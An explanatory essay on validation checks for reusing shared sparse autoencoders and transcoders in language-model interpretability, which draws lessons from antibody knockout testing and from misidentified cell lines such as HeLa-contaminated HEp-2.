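# Validation standards for shared sparse autoencoders and transcoders: what to check before reuse

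## What a shared sparse dictionary is and how others reuse it

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into parts they can name. The two common kinds are the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the transcoder. A few groups train dictionaries and put them online, and many others download them to make claims about what a model is representing at a given moment, for instance that a passage is in French or which word is about to come. These claims depend on the quality of the dictionary as well as on the model, so a user who has not examined the dictionary is assuming that it is good.

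### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,304 entries. Each layer also contains a feedforward block, the MLP, whose units researchers call neurons.

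Some neurons in a model can be understood by noting what makes them respond, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked at how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In the layer they examined, they found no neuron for red, only three polysemantic neurons that were active together.

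The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each concept as a direction in activation space. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. Any further direction must overlap with some of the others, so measurements of one concept pick up interference from the concepts it overlaps with. Storing extra concepts this way is still useful if only a few are present at a time, because interference is then rare. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small artificial networks and thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

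Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two concepts start at right angles, each on its own neuron, and both are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both concepts, but the concepts' directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Superposition is a well-motivated assumption for full-sized language models, and sparse dictionaries rely on that assumption.

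### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, one can try to learn the list. An SAE does this in two steps. For an activation x,

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per feature, b is a constant, and f is the activation function, a fixed rule that sets most values to zero. The result z holds one number per feature. The second line is the decoder, which weights the columns of D by z, sums them, and adds a constant c to give the reconstruction x̂. Each feature therefore has an encoder row that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds when it does. Many papers use the term "latent" instead of "feature" because "feature" can imply that the unit matches something the model itself uses.

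Features far outnumber dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features, 32 for every dimension of the activation. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, and it pushes the SAE towards using few features at once. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the second term, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating it into distinct features. A large λ makes the SAE lose information, and a small one leaves too many features active to interpret. Neither term directly rewards a direction for matching a concept that the model uses, but researchers hope that sparsity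 will produce such directions.

The penalty also shrinks the values in z, even when the right features fire. Partly for that reason, several choices of f are now in use, and some control sparsity without this penalty.

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the others.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so that k features are active on average but the number varies from token to token.
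- JumpReLU zeroes every value below a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature, and leaves larger values as they are.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses the same method to predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder takes the MLP's input as x, and its decoder produces ŷ = Dz + c, an estimate of the MLP's output y. The error term becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². A transcoder therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point in the model.

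This makes it easier to trace how one layer influences another. When a later feature j is active, an earlier feature i contributes directly to it by zᵢ times the dot product of i's decoder direction and j's encoder row. Only zᵢ depends on the text, since the dot product is computed from the weights. Shi and colleagues caution that this product is a property of the transcoder, and describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP.

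### Three directions in two dimensions

A small example, following Shi and colleagues, shows how superposition can work and how it fails. Three directions of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose a dictionary's encoder and decoder have both learned exactly these directions, with no constants and with ReLU as f.

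If only the first concept is present, at strength 3, then x = (3, 0) and the encoder's dot products are 3, −1.5 and −1.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, giving z = (3, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (3, 0) with no error. The other two concepts are also recovered exactly when present alone, so two dimensions can represent three concepts that appear one at a time.

Now suppose the second concept is also present, at strength 2. The activation x is 3d₁ + 2d₂ = (2, 1.73), and the dot products are 2, 0.5 and −2.5. So z is (2, 0.5, 0) and the decoder returns (1.75, 0.43). The squared error is 1.75, a quarter of x's squared length of 7. The reading is worse than that figure suggests, because the second concept comes out at 0.5 when its true strength is 2. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder could distinguish this from an activation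 with no concepts present.

If the matrices stay the same and only f changes, from ReLU to JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, the value 0.5 falls below the threshold. Then z becomes (2, 0, 0), which loses the second concept, and the squared error rises to 3 out of 7. A user can't tell from the matrices which f is correct, so they have to learn it from the supplier.

Suppliers sometimes don't state a dictionary's activation function. Shabalin and Piotrowski used one such transcoder, for Llama 3.2 1B, and tried both TopK and ReLU. The fraction of variance unexplained (squared error divided by the variance of what the dictionary should rebuild) was 0.15 with TopK and 0.99 with ReLU. A value of 0.99 is about as bad as predicting the average every time.

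### Why groups share dictionaries

People reuse shared dictionaries partly to save computing power, though the saving depends on how much of a model they want to cover. Korznikov and colleagues needed about twelve hours on a single A100 graphics processor to train each of their SAEs. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope suite has more than 400 SAEs, spread over the layers of several models. Shi and colleagues report that training the suite took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Few users could train a suite that large.

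Another reason to share a dictionary is that training gives each feature an index but no name, and the index means nothing outside that dictionary. The post *Announcing Neuronpedia* shows a feature that responds to Star Wars, number 21474 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Two groups can refer to it by that number only if they have the same dictionary.

Most people would look up a shared dictionary on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as a public database of features, activations and explanations, with tools that need no graphics processor. It hosts dictionaries from suppliers such as OpenAI, EleutherAI and Apollo Research. Each feature's page shows the passages on which the feature fires most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely as the next word. Shu and colleagues reproduce the page for a feature that fires on a passage about cooking starch and makes "food",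 "Food" and "FOODS" more likely. A reader can label this feature within seconds. That speed is much of the site's attraction, but it is also a hazard. Neuronpedia's developers caution in the *Introduction* that top examples can mislead, so they let visitors test a feature on their own text.

### One reuse, from download to published claim

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked whether language models represent a word before they write it and use that representation to choose the words leading up to it. Their simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an accountant". To write "an" reliably, a model needs some representation of "accountant" one word early. They gave 458 descriptions of professions and objects to five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest wrote "an" in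 over 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen needed a dictionary only to explain these results. Inside the models, they found transcoder features for words like "accountant" that activate features for the right article, and they conclude that such planning grows with scale.

The transcoders are in mwhanna's *Qwen-3 Transcoders* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the set for the 4B model showed about 1,460 downloads. Neuronpedia's *10-TRANSCODER-HP*, the page for one layer of that set, credits Hanna and Piotrowski. Even though a supplier was also a user, the public descriptions disagree. Hanna and Ameisen call the files ReLU transcoders, while Shabalin and Piotrowski list the Qwen-3 transcoders as JumpReLU. The two types are equivalent only if every threshold is zero. In the collection, the names of the 1.7B and 14B sets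 end in "lowl0", which suggests a sparser setting (L0 is the average number of features active per token). Shabalin and Piotrowski give the names without that ending, perhaps as shorthand or because they used another release. Hanna presumably loaded the right files correctly, but a stranger working from the papers might not.

Next the user attaches the transcoder to the model. The Neuronpedia page lists the MLP input as the attachment point, and Hanna and Ameisen specify that this is after the preceding normalisation step. If the user attaches it before normalisation, the encoder receives inputs on the wrong scale, but features will still fire and someone can still label them.

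The prompts may also differ from the text the transcoder was trained on. The same page lists the Pile, a large collection of mostly English documents, under "Dataset", but it is unclear whether the transcoder trained on that text or Neuronpedia only searched it for examples. Hanna and Ameisen's prompts include chat-formatted instructions and some Spanish, and features that fit ordinary documents may fit such prompts less well. Other users apply transcoders across model versions. Hanna and Ameisen used the software circuit-tracer, whose package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a demonstration that applies transcoders from the base version of Gemma 2 to the instruction-tuned version.

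In circuit tracing, the software maps which features drive which others. It replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, which equals whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt. With the error term, the replacement reproduces the original output exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the output at this stage doesn't show whether the reconstruction is bad. A bad reconstruction leaves more of the explanation in error terms, which have no interpretation.

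Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as relevant to planning if it was active on the prompt's last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of its ten top passages. The count is zero if the model has no representation of the word, but also if the transcoder has no working feature for it. Another training run might have produced no "accountant" feature, or three. The counts also depend on how many features are active overall. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured one layer per model and found an average of 19 active features for the 1.7B transcoder, 35 for 4B, 44 for 8B and 56 for 14B. Hanna and Ameisen report many active planning features in the 14B model and hardly any in the smallest ones. If both studies used the same transcoders, part of that difference may come from the transcoders rather than the models.

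Setting the features they found to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had failed. Multiplying random features gave no improvement. This is good evidence that these features carry something the model uses to choose the article. It is weaker support for the comparison between sizes, because each size has its own dictionary and the test doesn't measure what a dictionary left out.

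### Dictionaries as reagents

In a biology laboratory, a reagent is a substance, such as an antibody, that staff buy to detect something else. The word also applies to any tool that one group makes and others use for detection, usually taking its quality for granted. A shared dictionary is a reagent in this wider sense. The group that trains and publishes it is the supplier, and the group that applies it is the user. Users have limited time, and skipping one check can make a later one give a false result, as the transcoder with an error of 0.15 or 0.99 shows, so users need to know which checks to do first.

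Interpretability research offers four candidate checks. Reconstruction is how closely the dictionary's output matches the vector it should rebuild, and how much worse the model predicts the next token when that output replaces the vector. The dead-feature share is the fraction of features that never fire, or fire below a stated rate, on a stated amount of text. Distribution match is how closely the supplier's model and training text resemble the user's. Feature stability is the probability that a similar feature reappears when someone retrains the dictionary with a different random seed.

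Biologists have more experience relying on other people's tools, and they add two checks. The first is authentication, which confirms that a material is correctly labeled. The second is the negative control, a test on a sample known not to contain the target, so any positive result must be false.

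## Research antibodies: testing a reagent where its target is absent

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular site on another molecule. To find out whether a cell contains a certain protein, a biologist buys an antibody that should bind to that protein, adds it to the sample, and uses a dye or an enzyme to show where it has stuck. Kahn, Virk and colleagues (2024), in *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research*, put the number of research antibodies on sale at more than six million, up from about 10,000 some fifteen years earlier.

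An antibody can miss its target, making a protein seem absent when it is there, or bind something else, making the protein seem present when it isn't. Many antibodies bind several other proteins as well as their target. Binding the wrong protein is harder to notice than missing the right one because it produces a signal. If that signal also makes biological sense, the error can stay hidden until someone tests the antibody independently (Duchêne, 2026, *Better antibodies, better science*). *Why Bax detection in >1400 publications might be flawed* (Entrop, Wieske and Rehm, 2024) raises the possibility of such errors in a large literature on Bax, a protein that helps trigger cell death.

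A dictionary feature can fail in the same two ways, by not firing when its concept is present or by firing on something else.

### The five validation strategies

In September 2016 the International Working Group for Antibody Validation, a group of protein scientists, published recommendations for antibody producers and users. *Proposal for first validating antibody specificity strategies published* (2016) announced the recommendations, which set out five validation strategies.

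- Genetic strategies compare normal cells with cells in which researchers have removed the target's gene (a knockout) or turned down its activity (a knockdown). Any signal that remains in a true knockout comes from something other than the target. The cells have to survive without the gene, and some edited genes still yield a little protein.
- Orthogonal strategies compare the antibody's signal, across several samples, with a measurement that uses no antibody, such as the amount of RNA the gene produces. They expose an antibody whose signal doesn't rise and fall with the target. However, RNA is an unreliable guide to protein, and an antibody that also binds a similar protein can pass.
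- Independent-antibody strategies compare two antibodies that bind different sites on the same target. If the two agree, a stray protein is an unlikely explanation, since both would have to bind it. Suppliers often keep the binding site secret, so the user may not know whether the antibodies are independent.
- Tagged-protein strategies make cells produce the target with a label attached, then check that antibody and label agree. They rule out an antibody that cannot bind its target at all. The cells may produce far more of the protein than usual, which makes the antibody look more selective than it is.
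- Capture with mass spectrometry pulls out whatever the antibody binds and identifies it. Unexpected proteins show up directly, but some of them may have come along attached to the target.

The working group did not rank the strategies. It advised users to apply at least one and preferably several, according to *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies* (Biddle, Stylianou and colleagues, 2024). Kahn and colleagues do grade the strategies, and rate only the genetic ones high for specificity.

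A knockout is the strictest test because it changes only one thing. The normal and knockout cells come from the same line and contain the same thousands of other proteins, so a signal that persists without the target must come from one of those other proteins. A knockdown is a weaker test because some of the target remains, and a partly reduced signal is consistent with either correct or incorrect binding. The knockout is a full negative control because biologists can delete a gene cleanly. Controls for dictionaries take other forms because nobody can delete a concept from a language model that cleanly.

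### How YCharOS runs the test

The largest public programme of knockout testing is YCharOS (Antibody Characterization through Open Science), based at the Montreal Neurological Institute. *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance* (Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports YCharOS results for 614 commercial antibodies against 65 proteins. Disease charities and public funders had nominated most of the proteins. *A guide to selecting high-performing renewable antibodies for KIF5A (Q12840)* (Ayoubi, Alende and colleagues, 2026) shows the procedure in detail for ten antibodies against KIF5A, a protein that moves cargo along nerve cells.

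The researchers first looked for cells that make enough KIF5A to detect. A public database gives RNA levels for many cancer cell lines, and YCharOS requires a level of at least 2.5 on the database's logarithmic scale. They chose U-87 MG, which has a KIF5A level of 4.1 and was available from a manufacturer in a knockout version. Five companies provided the antibodies. YCharOS tests every antibody in three applications, regardless of the supplier's recommendations, but skips the third for proteins that cells secrete.

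In a western blot, the team breaks the cells open, unfolds their proteins and separates them by size. The antibody then marks a band wherever it binds. The team runs material from normal and knockout cells side by side, and an antibody passes if its band disappears in the knockout and it marks no other protein. If an antibody marks other proteins as well as the target, YCharOS classes it as "specific, non-selective", which does not count as a pass.

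In immunoprecipitation, the antibody is attached to small beads and pulls the target protein out of a solution where the protein stays folded. To pass, the antibody must capture at least 10% of the target in the starting material. The team measures this with an antibody that has already done well in the western blot. The test covers only one of the two failures, because it doesn't show whether the antibody captures other proteins too, as Biddle and Virk (2023) caution in *YCharOS open antibody characterisation data*.

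Immunofluorescence shows where the protein is in a cell. The team labels normal and knockout cells with different dyes, mixes them in one dish and photographs them together, so that both kinds get the same staining and lighting. The signal in normal cells has to be at least 1.5 times that in knockout cells.

If an antibody gives no signal at all, the antibody may not work or the cells may not make the protein. Testing many antibodies at once usually settles this, because if even one works, the protein is present. Scientific advisers and the participating companies review each report before YCharOS posts it on the open archive Zenodo. YCharOS does not score the antibodies in its reports, because the results depend on the protocol and the cells. For KIF5A, the team found good antibodies for each application, but it used one cancer cell line and did not repeat the experiments on separate batches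 of cells.

### Pass rates and the manufacturers' response

Results for the 614 antibodies depended heavily on how they were made. Polyclonal antibodies are mixtures from the blood of immunised animals and vary between batches. Monoclonal antibodies come from a single line of cultured cells. Recombinant antibodies come from a known DNA sequence, so makers can reproduce them.

| Application | Polyclonal | Monoclonal | Recombinant |
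|---|---|---|---|
| Western blot | 27% | 41% | 67% |
| Immunoprecipitation | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Immunofluorescence | 22% | 31% | 48% |

Biddle, Stylianou and colleagues give overall pass rates of 49.8%, 43.6% and 36.5% for the three applications. The breakdown by type implies a lower rate for western blots, about 43%. On either figure, an antibody picked at random from this set is more likely than not to fail the intended test. Recombinant antibodies did best, though Ayoubi and colleagues note that they are newer and that suppliers may have checked them more carefully. The companies also chose which antibodies to submit, and most prioritized monoclonal and recombinant ones, so the wider market may be worse.

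Only 39% of the 293 antibodies that suppliers recommended for immunofluorescence passed the knockout test. The pass rate was 38% when suppliers had relied on orthogonal evidence, compared with 16 out of 20 when they had used genetic evidence. Twenty is a small sample, but this is the most direct evidence that knockout testing catches errors that a weaker method misses. The gap was much narrower for western blots, where 80% of antibodies with orthogonal support and 89% with genetic support detected their target.

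The results conflicted with the supplier's recommendation for 409 antibodies. The suppliers withdrew 73 of these and changed the recommended uses of 153. For 50 of the 65 proteins, the team found a monoclonal or recombinant antibody already on the market that passed in western blots, but buyers had no reliable way to identify it without the test results.

### The papers that used failed antibodies

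Biddle, Cooper and colleagues looked for validation evidence in papers that had used the worst-performing antibodies (*Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples*, *PLOS Biology*, October 2026). They started with the 97 antibodies, out of 614, that had failed every application in which YCharOS tested them. They excluded three intended for a different kind of experiment and found publications for 35 of the rest. Of 785 papers, 760 gave enough information to classify, and only 120 of those (15.8%) presented evidence from any of the five strategies.

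Only 20 of the papers with evidence used a knockout, the strictest kind. Knockdown appeared in 83 and tagged or overproduced protein in 40, with some papers using more than one method. The 640 papers with no evidence used at least 8,064 animal samples and 4,424 human tissue samples.

Biddle and colleagues also surveyed 107 researchers and students, 77 of whom (72.0%) said they had used at least one recommended method. That count includes people who had compared cells known to make the protein with cells known not to, a comparison many suppliers regard as orthogonal evidence. On a stricter definition, the share is 58.9%. Only 36 had heard of the five-strategy framework, and 44 of the 77 had used just one strategy.

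The 72.0% and 15.8% figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far researchers overstate their care. Survey respondents reported which methods they had used when trying a new antibody, so someone who ran one good test years ago is among the 72.0%. The 15.8% is a share of papers, each assessed for one particular antibody. Selection probably lowers this figure too. A user who tests one of these 97 antibodies properly will often see it fail and buy another, so no paper using the failed antibody is published. Papers that did use failed antibodies should therefore over-represent people who skipped the test. Biddle and colleagues accept that papers using better antibodies might show a different rate.

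Some of the 640 groups may also have tested their antibody without reporting it. If 30% had done so, the number of animal samples at risk would fall from 8,064 to 5,645, which is still large. The survey is weaker evidence because three-quarters of the respondents worked in the UK, 40% were doctoral students, and people who answer a questionnaire about antibody testing are probably more interested in it than most. Biddle and colleagues present the survey as exploratory.

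Their global estimate needs the most caution. They counted the samples in papers that used since-withdrawn antibodies without validation and divided by 97, which gave about 23 animal and 35 human tissue samples per failed antibody. Multiplying by 15.8% of a market of one to two million distinct antibodies gives 4–7 million animal samples and 6–11 million human ones. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out failed antibodies still on sale. That holds only if antibodies elsewhere on the market fail as often, and are used as much, as those in the panel, which covered proteins that funders chose for their importance to disease.

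The survey is more useful on how people choose antibodies. Previous use in the laboratory and data in the literature each mattered to 77.6% of respondents, the supplier's reputation to 68.2%, and citations to 56.1%. In a focus group, one participant said, "I've just been told what to pick." For validation data, 70.1% of survey respondents valued a single western blot band at the right size, slightly more than the 63.6% who valued knockout or knockdown controls, although another protein can produce such a band.

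When research groups choose an antibody because earlier papers used it, a bad one stays in use, and each new paper gives the next group a reason to buy it. Download counts for a dictionary are the same kind of evidence, since they show only that other people chose it, and those people may have had no better reason.

### Could a failed antibody work elsewhere?

YCharOS uses standard protocols, so an antibody that fails them may still work under another laboratory's conditions. For example, a western blot unfolds the protein, so an antibody that recognises a folded shape has nothing to bind. Other applications keep the shape but may hide the binding site. Among 471 antibodies that suppliers did not recommend for immunoprecipitation, 37% passed when tested for it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that failure in one or a few applications is not always a reason to take an antibody off the market.

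Biddle and Virk reply that the protocol can work, because other antibodies against the same protein usually pass under it. They add that antibodies that failed in immunofluorescence seldom had supporting data in the literature, and that suppliers often withdrew them or changed their recommended use in response. These are persuasive reasons to buy an antibody that passed, when one is available, rather than spend weeks searching for conditions that suit one that failed, but they don't prove that no such conditions exist.

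Biddle and colleagues found that the 20 papers that did report a knockout control for the failed antibodies had mostly tested different things from YCharOS. In 15 of the 20, the knockout material came from mice, whereas YCharOS had tested the human protein. Fourteen used the antibody to stain tissue or cells, but only four showed a knockout control for that use. Sixteen used polyclonal antibodies, which vary between batches. Biddle and colleagues also didn't check whether the signal had vanished in the knockouts, so we can't tell from these papers whether the failed antibodies work.

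A small study of five antibodies against the protein PPP2R5D suggests that results sometimes carry over. The antibodies that passed the three standard tests were also the only ones that worked on tissue sections. Biddle and colleagues cite the study but caution that results for one protein cannot establish a general pattern.

A test result therefore applies to an antibody in a particular application and kind of sample. Kahn and colleagues suggest using "characterisation" for describing what an antibody can do across standard tests, which anyone can do once and publish. They suggest "validation" for showing that the antibody works in the user's own experiment, which only the user can do. YCharOS itself recommends that users run at least a knockdown in their own system. A pass in western blots is no evidence that an antibody works in immunofluorescence, and a failure doesn't rule it out. A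 supplier's reconstruction figure for a dictionary likewise holds for the model, layer and text on which the supplier measured it.

### Identifiers and the cost of testing

A published test helps only if the reader can tell which antibody was tested. Many journals now ask for a Research Resource Identifier (RRID), a code that points to one product in a public registry. For instance, the antibody that YCharOS used to measure KIF5A has the RRID AB_3698333. Someone who sees that code in a paper can use it to find the test data.

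An RRID identifies only a catalogue entry, however, and Kahn and colleagues describe two resulting problems. Manufacturers license antibodies to other companies, which sell them under new names and new RRIDs, so a user who checks one antibody against an "independent" one may be comparing it with itself. Different batches of a polyclonal antibody also share an RRID even if they behave differently, which is why the KIF5A report lists lot numbers as well. Publishing an antibody's sequence would establish its identity, but companies fear that competitors would copy it. The cells used in a knockout test have RRIDs too, but they still need to be authenticated.

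A company also can't recover the cost of testing from one typical antibody. Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that testing the antibodies for one protein costs about $25,000, excluding the antibodies and knockout cells, while most antibodies bring in less than $5,000 in total sales. YCharOS received an average of 9.5 antibodies per protein, which lowers the cost to roughly $2,600 per antibody, and it publishes the results for everyone. Ayoubi and colleagues think that testing antibodies for all human proteins at industrial scale would cost about $50 million, compared with the estimated $1 billion that researchers waste on bad antibodies each year.

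Several parties currently share the costs. Public funders and charities paid for much of the YCharOS work, and companies donated antibodies and cells. The manufacturer Thermo Fisher Scientific states in *Validation of Antibody Specificity* that it has funded the working group behind the five strategies since 2015. Companies therefore help set the standards for their own products, although the YCharOS team that runs the tests has no commercial stake in the results.

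The rest of the validation is left to users, who named money and time as the main obstacles in the 2026 survey. Blades, Biddle and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, asked 32 experts from universities, journals, funders and manufacturers to rate 33 possible remedies. The panel judged 15 of them both effective and feasible by 2030, including grant budgets set aside for validation and identifiers assigned by the original manufacturer, so that resellers don't need to invent their own. Panel members said progress had been slow because each group could regard the problem as someone else's, and because most of the benefit of a test would go to people other than whoever paid for it.

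## Contaminated cell lines: checking identity before anything else

A knockout test works only if the cells are the ones named on the label, and for many cell lines they are not. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in culture, so laboratories can grow it for decades, freeze it and pass it on. Biologists use each line as a stand-in for the tissue it came from, such as a liver tumour. If other cells have replaced the originals, even careful experiments with repeatable results describe the wrong tissue.

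### How HeLa cells spread

HeLa, the first immortal human cell line, came from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks in 1951. Laboratories passed it around informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper (Weiskirchen 2026, *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*). HeLa cells divide unusually fast and grow in many culture media, as *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture* explains. If a few of them get into another culture, perhaps through a shared bottle of medium, they outgrow and eventually replace the original cells, but the label on the flask stays the same.

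In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler told a conference that 18 supposedly independent human cell lines were all HeLa. Nardone's *Eradication of Cross-Contaminated Cell Lines* lists Gartler's evidence, which included the fact that all 18 lines carried a variant of the enzyme G6PD found only in African Americans, and in about 30% of them. Even if all 18 donors had been African American, the chance of all 18 carrying the variant would be less than one in a billion.

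Reactions at the conference ranged from disbelief to acceptance. Walter Nelson-Rees, who ran a cell repository for the US National Cancer Institute, wrote 25 papers on contamination between 1970 and 1974 and recalled that none of them attracted much attention. A list in *Science* in June 1974 did, because it included HeLa cultures that many groups were using for breast cancer research. Harbut, Makris and colleagues report in *The history, landscape, and outlook of human cell line authentication and security* that the editor of *Nature* afterwards accused him of vigilantism, and that he received unsigned telegrams offering him a one-way ticket to a job in Uganda.

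### HEp-2, a throat cancer line that was HeLa

HEp-2 dates from 1955, and its users believed it came from a man's laryngeal cancer. It was one of the lines Gartler exposed as contaminated. Nardone reports that more than thirty years later, a literature search for 2000–2004 still found 470 entries for it. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) reports that editors at the *International Journal of Cancer* (IJC) still receive manuscripts that present HEp-2 as laryngeal cancer.

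Estimates of how many papers used HEp-2 depend on what the search counts. One search found 1,036 articles that specifically mention the wrong laryngeal origin. *The need for a worldwide consensus for cell line authentication* (Fusenig, Capes-Davis and colleagues, 2017) cites a count of 5,789 articles that used the cell line inappropriately. The largest figure, from a 2021 study by Christopher Korch and Amanda Capes-Davis, is 8,497 articles that "may have used" it inappropriately. *The International Journal of Cancer enforces strict quality control* (Souren, Falida and colleagues, 2023) reports that those articles had received an estimated 277,000 citations.

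Korch and Capes-Davis also estimated that research using HEp-2 and Intestine 407 cost $990 million. Intestine 407 is another HeLa culture, misidentified as embryonic intestine in 1,397 articles. The estimate works out to almost exactly $100,000 per article across both lines, so the total depends heavily on the article count. Not all of that money was wasted, since some experiments can use any human cell, but a study of how throat cancer responds to a drug needs throat cancer cells.

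Repeating such a study would not have exposed the error, because a second laboratory that ordered HEp-2 would also have received HeLa cells and would probably have confirmed the result. Souren and colleagues describe data from such cell lines as reproducible but meaningless.

### Short tandem repeat profiling

Today a laboratory can identify a human cell line by short tandem repeat (STR) profiling, which counts repeated DNA sequences at several places in the genome, called loci. At each locus, a sequence of two to six letters repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies between people. Each person inherits one version, or allele, from each parent, so a locus normally has one or two repeat counts.

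1. The laboratory extracts DNA from the culture.
2. A chemical reaction (PCR) makes many copies of the chosen loci and labels them with fluorescent dyes.
3. An instrument sorts the copies by length and records a peak for each allele.
4. Software converts each length into a number of repeats.
5. The user compares the numbers with a reference profile, for example in Cellosaurus, a free database with more than 9,000 profiles.

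According to Weiskirchen, the test costs under €40 and takes half a day. The American standard for the method, ASN-0002, now uses 13 loci. The chance that two unrelated people share a profile at all 13 is between one and three in a million billion.

Tumour cells can lose or gain alleles as they divide, so the comparison has to allow for some differences. Andrews, Lloyd and colleagues (2024), in *STRprofiler*, give the usual formula, known as the Tanabe score:

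score = 2 × shared alleles ÷ (alleles in the test sample + alleles in the reference)

The profiles below come from *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2017). SMMC-7721 is supposed to be a liver cancer line, and AsPC-1 is a pancreatic cancer line. The table shows the eight loci in the first version of the standard. An allele of 13.3 has 13 full repeats and three extra letters.

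| Locus | SMMC-7721 | HeLa | AsPC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5S818 | 11, 12 | 11, 12 | 12 |
| D13S317 | 13.3 | 12, 13.3 | 9, 12 |
| D7S820 | 12 | 8, 12 | 12, 13 |
| D16S539 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 11 |
| CSF1PO | 10 | 9, 10 | 10, 13 |
| vWA | 16, 18 | 16, 18 | 17 |
| TPOX | 12 | 8, 12 | 8, 10 |
| TH01 | 7 | 7 | 7, 9.3 |
| Number of alleles | 11 | 15 | 13 |

HeLa has all 11 of the SMMC-7721 alleles, so the score is 2 × 11 ÷ (11 + 15), or 85%. HeLa and AsPC-1 share six alleles, so their score is 2 × 6 ÷ (13 + 15), or 43%. Under the standard, a score of 80% or more is a match, 60–79% needs further investigation, and a lower score is a mismatch. SMMC-7721, the "liver cancer" line, is therefore HeLa that has lost four alleles. Unrelated lines score well above zero because some alleles are common. On all 13 loci, HeLa's score is 86% with SMMC-7721 and 36% with AsPC-1.

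Andrews and colleagues report that the 80% threshold is correct in 98–99% of cases. Testing too few loci can still produce a false match. Huang and colleagues found an 88.9% match between a bile duct cancer line and a lung cancer line on nine loci, but only 48.2% on 21, and a different DNA test confirmed that the lines were unrelated.

### What a matching profile leaves out

A match shows that the cells came from the right donor, but they may have other problems. *Standards for Cell Line Authentication and Beyond* (Almeida, Cole and Plant, 2016) compares what different tests detect. Standard STR kits copy only human DNA, so a laboratory needs an additional test for other species to detect mouse cells growing among human ones. If the whole culture is non-human, the kit produces no profile, which happened with 20 of the 278 samples that Huang and colleagues tested. *Genetic Profiling Reveals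 Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* reports that all six lines thought to come from one type of cancer were false, and only a species test showed that two of them were mouse and rat cells.

STR profiling also misses mycoplasma, bacteria that alter how cells behave, usually without changing their appearance. It doesn't show whether a genuine line has drifted over years in culture either. Huang and colleagues found that later cultures of nine well-known lines still shared 80–94% of the original profile, enough for a match, but cells can change in ways that the tested loci don't reflect.

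Mixtures are harder to interpret. When Huang and colleagues added HeLa cells to AsPC-1, the profile showed no sign of HeLa at 1% and clear extra alleles at 5%. A mixed sample can even pass if the user looks only at the match score. *Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) describes a culture that matched its reference at 83% but had three or more alleles at eight loci. Further analysis found a lung cancer line growing in it.

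The test also depends on a correct published reference. IJC editors once accepted a supposed lung cancer line because its profile matched nothing in the databases. Two years later, after a database update, the profile matched a liver cancer line.

Even so, this limited test should come before any test of quality. HeLa cells labelled HEp-2 can grow well, be free of mycoplasma and give consistent results, so quality tests like these would not reveal that they are the wrong cells. The user also needs to know which line a culture is to judge whether it is behaving normally, just as they need to know which dictionary a file contains to check it against published figures. The test costs €40 and the research behind a paper perhaps $100,000, so postponing the test saves very little.

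### How many cell lines are false

*The ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of the effect on the literature. It covers 451 lines from the public register of misidentified lines, all with no known authentic stock, so anyone using one of those names probably had the wrong cells. Horbach and Halffman searched for papers that named a line in the title, abstract or keywords, and for papers that cited the article first describing a line, which they could find for 255 of the lines. They found 32,755 papers, a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells, which had been cited about half a million times.

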